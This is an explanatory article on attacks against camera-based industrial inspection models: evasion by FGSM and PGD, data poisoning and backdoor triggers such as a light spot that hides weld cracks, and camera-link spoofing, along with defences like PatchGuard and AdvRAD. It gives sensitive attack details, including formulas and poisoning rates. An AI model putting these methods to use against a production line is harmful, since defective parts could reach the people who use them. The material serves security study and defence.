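# Detecting data poisoning and evasion attacks on industrial visual inspection models

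## How does a camera inspection system work, and where can an attacker interfere?

Industrial visual inspection uses cameras and image-analysis software to check manufactured parts for defects. On many production lines, the software now contains a neural network that engineers trained on pictures of earlier parts. This network, the *inspection model*, classifies each new part as good or defective, and the part then moves on or goes to scrap.

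An attacker can corrupt the images an inspection model learns from, which is a *poisoning attack*, or alter the images it judges, which is an *evasion attack*. Either can let defective parts through or send good ones to scrap. An *attack detector* is a method for deciding whether someone has tampered with an image, a label or a model. It does not look for defects, so an unaltered photograph of a scratched part should fail inspection without setting off the attack detector.

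### The logo line in Drachten

*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, checks the logo on its consumer products. A printer puts the logo on a product and then sends a signal that starts the inspection. A camera photographs the print, while lamps and a reflection box around the product keep the light the same between pictures. The picture goes to an industrial server, where a convolutional neural network (a common type of image model that works up from small local patterns) classifies it as good, double print or interrupted print. Good products continue to assembly, and the line discards the others.

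Staff gathered pictures of past products by hand and stored them on a separate server outside the production line. An engineer trains the model there and copies the finished file by hand to the industrial server, where the inspection software loads it. One image collection shows printed logos, with 2,700 good prints, 244 double prints and 620 interrupted ones. A second shows a decorative shaver part, with 203 good examples, 198 with flow lines and 191 with marks. Anastasiou and colleagues used both collections to test attacks and ways to detect altered images.

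Having a person copy the model from training to production by hand makes it harder to slip in a new model unnoticed. This protection is limited, because nobody can tell by looking at a model file whether its training images were sound.

### Three kinds of inspection model

The Drachten model is a *classifier*. It assigns the whole picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and it needs labelled examples of every class. An *object detector* also finds where in the picture a defect lies, usually by drawing a box around it. This suits products such as steel sheet, where the size and position of a flaw matter. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) examines an object detector.

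Both need images of defects, and a well-run factory produces few of them. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, adds that a real product can have more than 20 types of defect, so no collection is likely to cover them all. The usual solution is an *anomaly detector*, an inspection model that learns only from images of good parts and scores how far a new image departs from them. Researchers often call such models "unsupervised", but Baitieva and colleagues consider the word misleading and prefer "one-class". The distinction matters for security because someone must have confirmed that every training image shows a good part.

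### How PatchCore scores a part

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, one of the best-known anomaly detectors. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (August 2026) still used it as a baseline.

PatchCore starts from a network that somebody else has trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The network stays frozen, meaning that the factory's images do not change it. For each image, the network's middle layers produce a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe the texture and shape in each small region, or patch. Roth and colleagues chose the middle layers because the last ones lose detail about location and are biased towards ImageNet's categories, which have little to do with machine parts. PatchCore also averages each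 vector with its neighbours, so that a shift of a few pixels has little effect.

PatchCore stores the vectors from all the good training images in a *memory bank*. In the 2026 implementation, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 784 patches, so 250 training images give nearly 200,000 vectors, too many to search quickly. PatchCore therefore keeps only a small subset, aiming for every discarded vector to be close to one it keeps. Finding the best subset is computationally infeasible, so the program builds one greedily, adding at each step the vector farthest from those already kept. At a setting of 1%, about 2,000 vectors would remain. The greedy selection tends to keep unusual patches, including any from a defective part in the training set.

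To judge a new image, PatchCore computes the distance from each of its patches to the nearest vector in the bank and takes the largest of these distances:

$$s^* = \max_{p \in P(x)} \; \min_{m \in M} \lVert p - m \rVert$$

Here *P(x)* is the set of patches in the new image *x*, and *M* is the memory bank. Suppose 783 patches of a printed logo each lie within a distance of 2 from some stored vector, while one patch, where a letter is broken, lies at 6. The score is 6, so the part fails if the threshold is 4. Roth and colleagues then raise the score if the nearest stored vector is itself rare among the good parts. The 2026 implementation drops that adjustment and averages over the nine nearest vectors, so each patch's value depends less on any single unusual entry.

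Because the system takes the maximum over all patches, an attacker can get a good part rejected by pushing just one patch away from the bank. To get a defective part accepted, the attacker has to bring every suspicious patch back near the bank or place matching vectors in it beforehand.

### The vocabulary of attacks and scores

The definitions below largely follow *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, and *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023), which applies the terms to visual inspection. The examples are invented.

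| Term | Meaning | Example on a factory line |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning attack | Corrupting training images or labels so that the resulting model misjudges some or all parts | Someone relabels interrupted prints as good before training |
| Evasion attack | Altering an image at inspection time so that a trained model misjudges it | Someone changes a few pixel values in the picture of a double print, and the model passes it |
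| Backdoor | A planted rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern is present | The model rejects bad prints as usual, but passes any picture with a grey dot in one corner |
| Trigger | The pattern that activates a backdoor | The grey dot |
| White-box access | Full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters | A contractor has a copy of the model file |
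| Black-box access | No view inside the model; the attacker works from its answers or from a substitute model | A line worker sees which parts the model rejects |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants | The model passes 80 of 100 altered pictures of defective parts: 80% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of untampered images that an attack detector flags | The attack detector flags 20 of 1,000 ordinary pictures: 2% |
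| AUROC | The probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | At 0.9, a random defective part outscores a random good part nine times in ten |

A backdoor is one result of poisoning, and it is hard to notice because the model still performs well on ordinary parts. Cinà and colleagues distinguish it from *indiscriminate* poisoning, which raises the overall error rate, and from *targeted* poisoning, which makes the model fail on a few chosen items. They also note that an attacker without access to the real model can often train a substitute on similar data, design an attack against it, and then use that attack on the real one. Part of this is easy with PatchCore because its feature network is usually a standard public one, so an outsider lacks only the memory bank and the threshold.

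Researchers report AUROC for two different tasks, and the numbers are not interchangeable. The positive cases are defective parts for an inspection model and tampered images for an attack detector. PatchCore's AUROC at finding defects reached 0.996 on MVTec AD, a laboratory benchmark with 15 product and texture categories, but only 0.88 when Baitieva and colleagues ran it on VAD, a dataset with real production defects. Neither figure measures attack detection. A plant also can't use AUROC alone to predict how many alarms to expect in a shift, because that depends on where it sets the threshold and how rare the positive cases are.

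### What an attacker must control, and what there is to gain

An attacker's two basic aims are to get defective parts shipped and to get good parts scrapped. A supplier selling substandard goods would have reason to want the first, while a saboteur or an extortionist might want either. Baitieva and colleagues note that a missed defect costs a manufacturer far more than a false rejection. False rejections still cost money, though, and Anastasiou and colleagues list higher production costs and lost machine time among the effects of faulty inspection. If the model does more than accept or reject parts, an attacker can also have subtler aims. The steel study discusses attacks that make the model understate how critical a flaw is or misjudge its size.

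Each attack needs control over some particular point between the camera and the finished model.

| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The part itself | Marks on the part, or objects in view of the camera | Setting off a backdoor that is already in the model, so that marked defects pass |
| Camera or data link | The camera's settings, its network connection or its wiring | Evasion, false pictures or added triggers; defects pass or good parts fail |
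| Industrial server | Write access to the images or the model file | Evasion, or a swap of the whole model, with either result |
| Training server | Write access to the stored images and labels | Poisoning or a backdoor, with either result |
| Labelling | A job at the labelling firm, or an account there | Wrong labels, so that the model learns to pass certain defects |
| Supplied dataset | The source from which the factory obtains images | Poisoning without ever entering the factory |
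| Pretrained model | The file that the factory downloads and builds on | A backdoor that no check of the factory's own images would reveal |

Anastasiou and colleagues assume that an attacker targeting the Drachten factory breaks into the camera, the industrial server or the training server. Since Philips collected its own images, an attacker would need access to the company's systems, or help from someone who has it, to poison them. Other factories give attackers more opportunities. Cinà and colleagues describe companies that gather training data from outside sources, adapt a downloaded model, or hand the whole training job to a contractor. The contractor could plant a backdoor in a model that still passes the customer's accuracy test.

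In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about the access attackers could get to their systems. Only 6.6% said that third parties could reach their training data. The conditions for white-box evasion by an outsider held for 4.1%, and the conditions for black-box evasion held for 34.6%. Reliance on third-party models was more common, with 48.1% saying they fine-tuned such models (trained them further on their own data).

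These figures come from many industries, with about one in eleven respondents in the automotive sector, and they concern outsiders. An employee or a maintenance contractor may have more access. Even so, the figures suggest that much research assumes attackers have more access than they usually do. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticizes evasion studies in particular for commonly giving the attacker direct and unrestricted use of a model isolated from the system around it. In practice, an attacker must first find out what the model is and how to reach it, and ordinary security monitoring may detect those efforts. On an inspection line, a black-box attacker who could only submit physical parts would get one answer per part, so the hundreds of trial queries used in many published attacks would be slow and conspicuous.

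### Tampering with the camera's data link

Of the points in the table, the link between camera and computer gives an attacker the most direct control over the images the model receives. Many factory cameras send their pictures over ordinary network cable using the GigE Vision standard, which Quality Magazine describes as widely adopted in machine vision. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) built a tool that exploits GigE Vision and tested it on a car, using an industrial-type camera.

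A GigE Vision camera sends each picture uncompressed, as a series of packets. The first packet gives the width, height and time, the next ones carry the pixels row by row, and the last marks the end of the frame. In the simplest attack, the attacker pauses the camera, sends a prepared picture to the receiving software, and restarts the camera. A stealthier attack leaves the camera running and delivers forged packets for a few rows just before the genuine ones arrive. Peri and Wool used this method to insert a stop sign or a red light while changing less than 10% of the frame, and an object detector recognised the inserted objects. The GigE Vision standard does not require the receiving software to check that packet numbers are in order, and one common program does not check.

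The attacker needs access to the same network and must be able to intercept traffic between the camera and the computer. Peri and Wool assumed that this attacker has no time to catch the current picture, alter it and send it on, and can only insert material prepared in advance. This would seriously hinder many evasion attacks, because they calculate the alteration from the image they are changing. An attacker in a factory could instead replay an old picture of a good part whenever a defective one passes the camera. The old picture contains no suspicious noise, so a detector that looks for traces of pixel manipulation would not flag it.

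Checks on the link itself look more promising here. Peri and Wool found that passive checks, on timestamps or sudden changes in colour, caught naive attackers but missed more careful ones. They then had the computer randomly change the picture width it requested from frame to frame and check that each picture matched. The best attack against this defence had a 0.2% chance of keeping a false stop sign in view for 0.2 seconds, while stopping the car takes about 2.5 seconds. The result assumes that the attacker cannot read the camera's control commands. MVTec, a maker of machine vision software, recommends plugging the camera straight into the computer's network adapter to avoid interference from other traffic. A direct cable also leaves no shared network for an intruder to use.

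An attacker with physical access can also tamper with the wires between the image sensor and its processor. In *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023) coupled an attack circuit to those wires and overwrote part of the signal, which put a small mark in the top left corner of the picture. They had already planted a backdoor in the model by adding the mark to 5% of the training images. The model classified 91% of normal traffic sign images correctly, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time. One advantage of this method is that the electronic mark stays in the same place in the picture, while a sticker on a sign shifts position as the car approaches. On a line like the one in Drachten, with a fixed camera and a light box, a sticker would also stay in the same place, so an attacker might not need the electronics.

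An attacker who takes over the camera doesn't need data poisoning or evasion. The security company Nozomi Networks found nine vulnerabilities in the Cognex IS2000M-120, a smart camera that inspects parts on production lines. All nine are conventional software flaws that can be exploited without any knowledge of machine learning. An attacker able to intercept traffic on the camera's network could record an encrypted password and reuse it to log in. A user with limited rights could create an administrator account. Any user of the workstation that manages the camera could edit the backup files that specify which inspection tasks the camera runs. Cognex regards the product line as legacy equipment and plans no patches.

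### Real incidents and laboratory demonstrations

There appears to be no public report of an attack on the inspection model of a working factory. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it knew of no public exploitation of the Cognex camera vulnerabilities when it published *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* in September 2025. The *Case Studies Page*, an early list of attacks on machine learning systems, has eleven entries, none of which concerns a factory. The nearest is a camera hijack against a face recognition system.

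Attackers have poisoned other kinds of system. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who fed deliberately mislabelled pictures to Google's image search. Factories are also frequent victims of ordinary cybercrime. Wiley Industry News' *Cybersecurity has become a basic requirement for industry* quotes FBI figures of 258 ransomware attacks and 75 data breaches in US critical manufacturing. Criminals do get into manufacturers' computer systems, but these figures don't show that any of them tampered with inspection.

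Everything known about attacks on inspection models themselves comes from the laboratory. Anastasiou and colleagues altered real images from Philips in software rather than attacking the running line. In the steel study, researchers poisoned a training set of industrial images. At IMECE's *Securing Advanced Manufacturing* session, researchers described altering pictures of threaded fasteners to mislead a classifier. The two attacks on camera links used a test car and a bench set-up with traffic signs. Together, these studies show that the individual steps work, but none carries an attack through from a break-in to a wrongly shipped part.

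The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports of all kinds of AI security incidents with newly collected ones, for a total of just 32. Published accounts often left out crucial details about the company and the application. Manufacturers have little reason to publicise such a failure. They may also fail to recognise one, because a customer who returns a defective part can't tell whether it passed inspection because of an altered image or an ordinary model error.

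## How badly can altered images mislead an inspection model?

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes an ordinary picture of a part that a trained model classifies correctly and looks for a change too small for a person to notice but large enough to reverse the classification. Random noise of that size seldom does this. The attacker gets a much larger effect by calculating whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards a mistake.

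### One step or many

The calculation uses the same mathematics as training. During training, a number called the *loss* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and a *gradient* shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters went up slightly. The training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker with white-box access leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

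$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *x'* the altered one, *L* the loss, and *ε* the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the full *ε*. Brightness values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually write *ε* as a fraction of 255, so 2/255 allows a change of two levels and 8/255 allows eight.

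Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size *α* and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

The clip operation keeps each pixel value within *ε* of the original and between 0 and 255. The invented example below sets *ε* to two levels and uses PGD steps of one level.

| Pixel | Original | FGSM | PGD, step 1 | PGD, step 2 | PGD, step 3 |
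|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 120 | 118 | 119 | 118 | 118 |
| Edge of a scratch | 200 | 202 | 201 | 200 | 199 |
| Glare | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

The background pixel has a negative gradient throughout, so PGD darkens it to the limit of 118. At the edge of the scratch, the gradient is positive at first but turns negative once the surrounding pixels have changed. FGSM sets this pixel to 202 in its single step, whereas PGD takes several steps and can reverse direction. The glare pixel is already at maximum brightness. Each change is tiny, but a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000 values, and the attack pushes almost all of them in a harmful direction at once.

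### The soother experiment

The EU research project STAR tried these attacks on pictures of the "cherry", the upper part of a baby's soother made by Philips. A defect in this part could harm a child. Rožanec and colleagues reported in 2023 that the classifiers classified 93–98% of the unaltered pictures correctly. FGSM and PGD each cut accuracy to below 30%, as did DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that will make the model assign a picture to a different class. NewtonFool, which gradually lowers the model's confidence in its original classification, reduced accuracy only to 84%.

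The project then tested four ways of cleaning a picture before the model classifies it. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, spatial smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours, and total variation minimisation rebuilds the picture with less pixel-to-pixel variation. The first three restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, but total variation minimisation failed. None of the four worked against FGSM or PGD. A likely reason is that DeepFool stops altering the picture as soon as the model's answer changes, so a little smoothing is enough to restore the original answer, while FGSM and PGD use all of the permitted change.

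A fifth defence, *adversarial training*, trains the model on attacked images. Rožanec and colleagues judged it the best of the five, though their discussion doesn't state its accuracy or the size of the alterations. Their accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error, so readers can't tell how many defective soothers would have passed.

### Attacking an anomaly score

An anomaly detector gives a score instead of choosing a class, so the attacker works on the score directly. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, adapt PGD by putting the anomaly score *S* in place of the loss:

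$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t \pm \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

The attacker uses the plus sign to raise a good part's score and the minus sign to lower a defective part's score.

In the PatchCore example, one broken letter in a printed logo scores 6 against a threshold of 4. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the distance between the broken letter's feature vector and the nearest vector in the memory bank, then changes the pixels to shrink that distance. PatchCore's score is the largest distance of any patch, so after a few steps a different patch may have the highest value, and the next step then targets that patch. This favours PGD, which takes several steps, over FGSM, which takes only one.

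Nafez and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps with an *ε* of 8/255. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.039 on MVTec AD, and from 0.951 to 0.017 on VisA, another public collection of product images. Six other standard detectors scored between 0.980 and 0.999 on MVTec AD before the attack and between 0 and 0.137 after it. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCore still fell to 0.072 on MVTec AD with a smaller *ε* of 2/255.

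An AUROC of 0.039 is far below chance and means that the attacked detector almost always gives a good part a higher anomaly score than a defective one. The AUROC falls this far because the test alters every picture, raising the scores of all the good parts and lowering those of all the defective ones. A supplier who wanted bad parts accepted would alter only the pictures of defective parts, and the AUROC would probably fall less. The results show that an attacker can move scores a long way in either direction. They don't include the share of defective parts that would pass at a particular threshold, which a plant would need to know.

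An attack with too few steps can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *OmniAL* (2023), Zhao tested detectors with only five steps of PGD and measured how well they located defective pixels. At 8/255, the pixel-level AUROC was 0.487 for an anomaly detector called DRAEM and 0.802 for Zhao's own detector. When Nafez and colleagues attacked DRAEM with 1,000 steps at the same limit, its pixel-level AUROC was 0.039. The two tests differ in other ways, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

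### Training with artificial defects

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training process. For each batch of pictures, the program runs a short PGD attack to find harmful alterations, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst alteration *δ* within the limit, and the outer part chooses model parameters *θ* that keep the loss low under that alteration.

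Anomaly detectors are particularly hard to defend against altered images because their training sets contain no defective parts. They can learn to withstand attacks that make good parts look bad, but their training includes no examples of attacks that make defects look good. When Nafez and colleagues applied adversarial training to PatchCore, its AUROC under attack on MVTec AD rose only from 0.039 to 0.143, while its AUROC on unaltered images fell from 0.991 to 0.923. The best of the six standard detectors they trained this way reached 0.267 under attack.

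PatchGuard trains the model on artificial defects. It first uses a standard network to find which regions of a defect-free picture belong to the object. It then places a tilted rectangle there, with sides 5–30% as long as the picture's, and distorts whatever is inside. Because the rectangle gives the exact location of the damage, PatchGuard can train the model to mark the damaged patches in both ordinary and attacked pictures.

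PatchGuard is a vision transformer, a network in which each image patch draws information from other patches. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks on brain scans did less harm when the patches drew on many others, so they added a training penalty for drawing on only a few. Under attack on MVTec AD, PatchGuard scored 0.711 with the penalty and 0.607 without it.

Mirzaei and colleagues, whose team overlaps with PatchGuard's, also create defects by distorting pictures of good parts. Their method, COBRA, builds on *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give similar feature vectors to two versions of the same picture and different ones to different pictures. This is a problem in inspection because the network learns to separate two good parts just because they appear in different photographs. Mirzaei and colleagues call these *spurious negative pairs*. Pushing good parts apart can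 narrow the gap between good and defective ones, which an attacker has to cross.

COBRA's loss gives extra weight to separating each good picture from its own distorted copy. If the copy still resembles a good part, the program distorts it again. On MVTec AD, ordinary contrastive learning with the same artificial defects gave an AUROC under attack of 0.587. Using COBRA's loss and a term that trains the network to classify pictures as good or distorted raised it to 0.751. Without artificial defects it was 0.108, so most of the protection depends on them.

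COBRA's result on carpet looks wrong, because the detector scored 0.607 on unaltered pictures but 0.849 under attack. An attacker can always leave the pictures alone, so a well-executed attack should never improve the detector's score. Either the attack failed to find harmful changes or the table contains an error. Capping the carpet score at 0.607 would lower the average under attack only slightly, to about 0.735.

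### Erasing the defect along with the attack

The defences used on the soother images cleaned each image before it reached the classifier. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, tried a stronger version of this approach for anomaly detectors. They added noise to an attacked image, used a *diffusion model* (a network trained to remove random noise from images) to remove both the noise and the attack, and passed the result to a standard anomaly detector.

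The cleaning also removed the defects. On toothbrush images from MVTec AD, light cleaning kept the AUROC at 0.936 on unaltered images, but it left so much of the attack in place that the AUROC on attacked images was only 0.322. The heaviest cleaning reduced the AUROC to 0.364 even on unaltered images. The best AUROC under attack at any setting was 0.506, about the same as guessing.

Their solution, AdvRAD, makes use of this side effect. The diffusion model has learned from good parts only, so it tends to repair defects as it removes noise. AdvRAD compares the repaired picture with the original and treats a large difference as a sign of a defect. To do this, it mixes random noise *η* into the picture *x* and then removes the network's estimate of that noise, $\hat\eta$, in one step:

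$$x_k = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta, \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-a}\,\hat{\eta}}{\sqrt{a}}$$

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. If an attacker has altered a picture of a scratched bottle, the repaired picture $\tilde{x}$ contains neither the scratch nor the attacker's changes. The method therefore no longer has to distinguish between them, and the scratch still stands out in the comparison.

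Under PGD with a limit of 2/255, AdvRAD's average AUROC was 0.811 on MVTec AD and 0.813 on VisA, but results varied widely between products. Its AUROC was 0.996 on grids and only about 0.39 on cables and pills, so an attacker could still do serious damage on cable and pill lines.

AdvRAD also has an advantage in an ordinary PGD test, because its random noise changes the gradient each time. Cao and colleagues accounted for this by averaging the gradient over 20 runs in their attack, and the VisA result dropped from 0.813 to 0.739. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models (2025)* reports a similar drop on MVTec AD, from 0.762 to 0.671, under an attack adapted to its defence.

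Cao and colleagues also calculated guarantees that hold against every possible attack up to a certain size. They added random noise to many copies of a picture and used the results to prove limits on how far an attacker could shift the average score. At the largest attack size they considered, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.982 for grids and 0.917 for toothbrushes, but only 0.667 for wood and 0.124 for bottles. Even this size is very small. Measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, it is 0.2, while changing every value in their pictures by two levels would give about 3.5.

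### What robustness costs

The table shows the average AUROC on unaltered pictures, followed by the average under PGD.

| Inspection model | Tested by | *ε* | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.991 → 0.039 | 0.951 → 0.017 |
| PatchCore with adversarial training | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.923 → 0.143 | 0.884 → 0.108 |
| PatchGuard | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.881 → 0.711 | 0.885 → 0.743 |
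| PatchCore | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.991 → 0.072 | 0.951 → 0.027 |
| COBRA | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.891 → 0.751 | 0.752 → 0.738 |
| AdvRAD | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.939 → 0.811 | 0.963 → 0.813 |

PatchGuard was tested on alterations four times as large as those used on the other two hardened models, so its lower score on MVTec AD doesn't show that it is the weakest. Under attack, all three perform far better than PatchCore, but none is good enough to inspect parts reliably.

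This protection makes inspection less accurate when nobody is attacking. With PatchCore's AUROC of 0.991, a random good part looks more suspicious than a random defective one in about one comparison in 110. With PatchGuard's 0.881, this happens in about one in eight. Nafez and colleagues and Mirzaei and colleagues both consider a slight loss of accuracy acceptable in return for robustness. That is hard to accept on a production line, where ordinary defects occur every day and no attack of this kind is known to have happened. AdvRAD loses less accuracy, and on unaltered VisA images it beats the standard detectors that Cao and colleagues compared it with.

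### From image files to physical parts

Nearly all these results assume an attacker who knows the model completely and can edit each picture between the camera and the model. Mirzaei and colleagues also tested COBRA, a hardened model, against a black-box attack, which requires less access. That attack reduced COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.891 to 0.834, while PGD reduced it to 0.751. The black-box attack may not be the weaker of the two against models that haven't been hardened.

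A moving production line might also leave too little time for a long attack. Mirzaei and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points, which can mean 10,000 gradient calculations for one picture. However, FGSM badly degraded the soother classifier's performance with a single step. Replaying an old picture of a good part would take no calculation, but a subtly altered picture still shows the right part if somebody checks it later.

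An attacker without access to the files would have to change the part, the lighting or the camera's view. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision (2022)*, the attacker must design the alteration on a computer, then manufacture it so that it is strong enough to mislead the model once the camera has captured it. The survey adds that changes in lighting or shape can weaken the alteration or make it useless. *Breaking the Illusion (2024)* tested printed patches on an object detector outside the factory setting and found that their effect depended heavily on their size, position, rotation, brightness and hue.

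A search found no physical tests on manufactured parts or on the lighting of an inspection line. The street and household scenes in other studies are a poor guide, because a factory's fixed camera and lighting would keep a patch looking the same each time. However, the patch itself might expose the attack, because a strange sticker should raise PatchCore's anomaly score. A smear of grease could therefore be enough to get a good part rejected, but hiding a scratch with a visible mark would be much harder. It may be easier to hide a defect this way from a classifier, which doesn't necessarily treat an unfamiliar mark as a defect.

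The hardened models may offer little protection against such marks. *PBCAT (2025)*, a study of object detectors, notes that altering every pixel is impractical in the physical world, and that training against alterations of that kind may work poorly against physical attacks. PatchGuard, for example, was trained on changes of up to eight levels, while a sticker can turn a black area white.

### Attacks through the transparency channel

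*An Integrated and Robust Vision System (2025)* examines a different digital attack on an object detector for threaded parts. Formats such as PNG can store a transparency value, called *alpha*, alongside the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Picture viewers use alpha to blend the image with a background, but some image-model software ignores it, so the model can receive a different picture from the one a person sees.

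The reported damage is severe. Recall, the share of real defects that the model finds, fell from 0.794 to 0.128. Precision, the share of its reported defects that are real, fell from 0.881 to 0.017. A patch added to the image file had little effect by comparison, and recall rose slightly to 0.840.

These numbers are hard to trust. The preprint reports a main accuracy score of 0.969 in one place and 0.813 in another for the same model without an attack. It has a placeholder where the name of its defence should be, and it claims to prevent more than 95% of the loss in accuracy without reporting an experiment that shows this. A peer-reviewed version also exists.

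The description of the attack is inconsistent too. The formula allows only a faint change, but in the worked example the picture shown to people and the picture given to the model have a mean squared difference of 0.205. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of 0.45, nearly half the range from black to white, so the model received what amounts to a different picture.

The proposed check reconstructs both pictures and raises an alarm if they differ too much, which takes less than 20 milliseconds. The preprint also recommends removing the transparency channel before inspection. This would not help if the model already ignores the channel, because the attacker's picture is in the colour values that remain. A simpler rule is to reject any file that contains transparency, since a camera sending raw pixels should not produce it. The attack could be more useful against stored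 training images, where a person checking the labels would see one picture while the model learned from another.

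## How much training data must be corrupted before defects are missed?

The amount depends mostly on whether the attacker can change labels. In an experiment on laser welding, mislabelling about 2% of the training frames planted a backdoor that made a model miss most cracks whenever a certain light appeared. When the labels stayed correct, planting a backdoor with the same effect required changing about 40% of the frames.

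### Why a model learns a backdoor

Training corrects a model in proportion to its mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives each picture of a weld a probability *p* of showing a crack, and the label *y* is 1 for a crack and 0 for a sound weld. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the correction to the model's raw score *z* (the number it converts into a probability) depends on the gap between the two:

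$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y$$

If a half-trained model gives a cracked weld a 0.9 probability of being defective, the gap between its prediction and the correct label is 0.1. If an attacker adds a spot of light to the picture and changes the label to "sound", the gap becomes 0.9, so the picture has nine times as much influence on training. Training then lowers the defect score for everything in the picture, including the crack and the light. Many other cracked welds with correct labels push the score for cracks back up, but none of them has the spot of light, so nothing corrects the link between the light and a sound weld.

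*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the result as a shortcut. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) points out that networks tend to learn the simplest features that predict a label. A fixed spot is a simpler feature than a crack.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) calculates the effect for a simplified network. If *π* is the poisoned share of the training data and *A* is the strength of the trigger, the trigger's influence on the decision grows roughly as

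$$\text{influence} \propto \pi A^4$$

Doubling the poisoned share therefore doubles the influence, but doubling the trigger's strength multiplies it by sixteen. The formula applies to a network that can learn new features. For one strong trigger, such a network needed about a tenth as much poisoned data as a purely linear model to reach a 50% attack success rate. Both models remained about 93% accurate on clean data.

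### Wrong labels and correct labels

In wrong-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of defective parts and labels them as good. This method's weakness is that anyone who opens the file can see a cracked weld labeled as good. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of good parts and leaves their labels unchanged.

Correct labels make the backdoor much harder to plant. If the model already gives a sound weld a crack probability of 0.1, the gap between *p* and *y* is only 0.1, and the model can close it by getting better at recognising sound welds, without using the trigger. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* tested this simple attack, with correct labels, on pictures of faces and animals, using triggers such as sunglasses and a tennis ball. The attack succeeded at most 0.1% of the time.

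The usual remedy is to corrupt the ordinary features of the poisoned images. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) explains that recognising these images then becomes a separate task that the clean data don't help with, so the network learns the trigger instead. The trigger must also look similar in every image so that what the network learns from a few carries over to the rest.

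### A spot of light that hides cracks in welds

Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025), in *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems*, tested both kinds of poisoning on videos from BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing. A laser welded 1 mm-thick steel sheets at 1 metre a minute while a machine stretched them sideways to make the seam crack. A camera recorded 778 frames a second, and a small convolutional network classified each frame as showing a crack or not. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.26%.

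The trigger imitates a stray lamp shining on the metal. A program adds brightness *T* to each pixel, strongest at the centre of the spot and fading to nothing at radius *R*:

$$T = I\left(1 - \frac{D}{R}\right)$$

*I* is the brightness added at the centre and *D* is the pixel's distance from it. With *I* at 170 levels and *R* at 19 pixels, a pixel halfway to the edge gains 85 levels. The spot covers about a seventh of the frame, so it is easy to see. Huo and colleagues chose it because stray light is common in welding and would not look suspicious.

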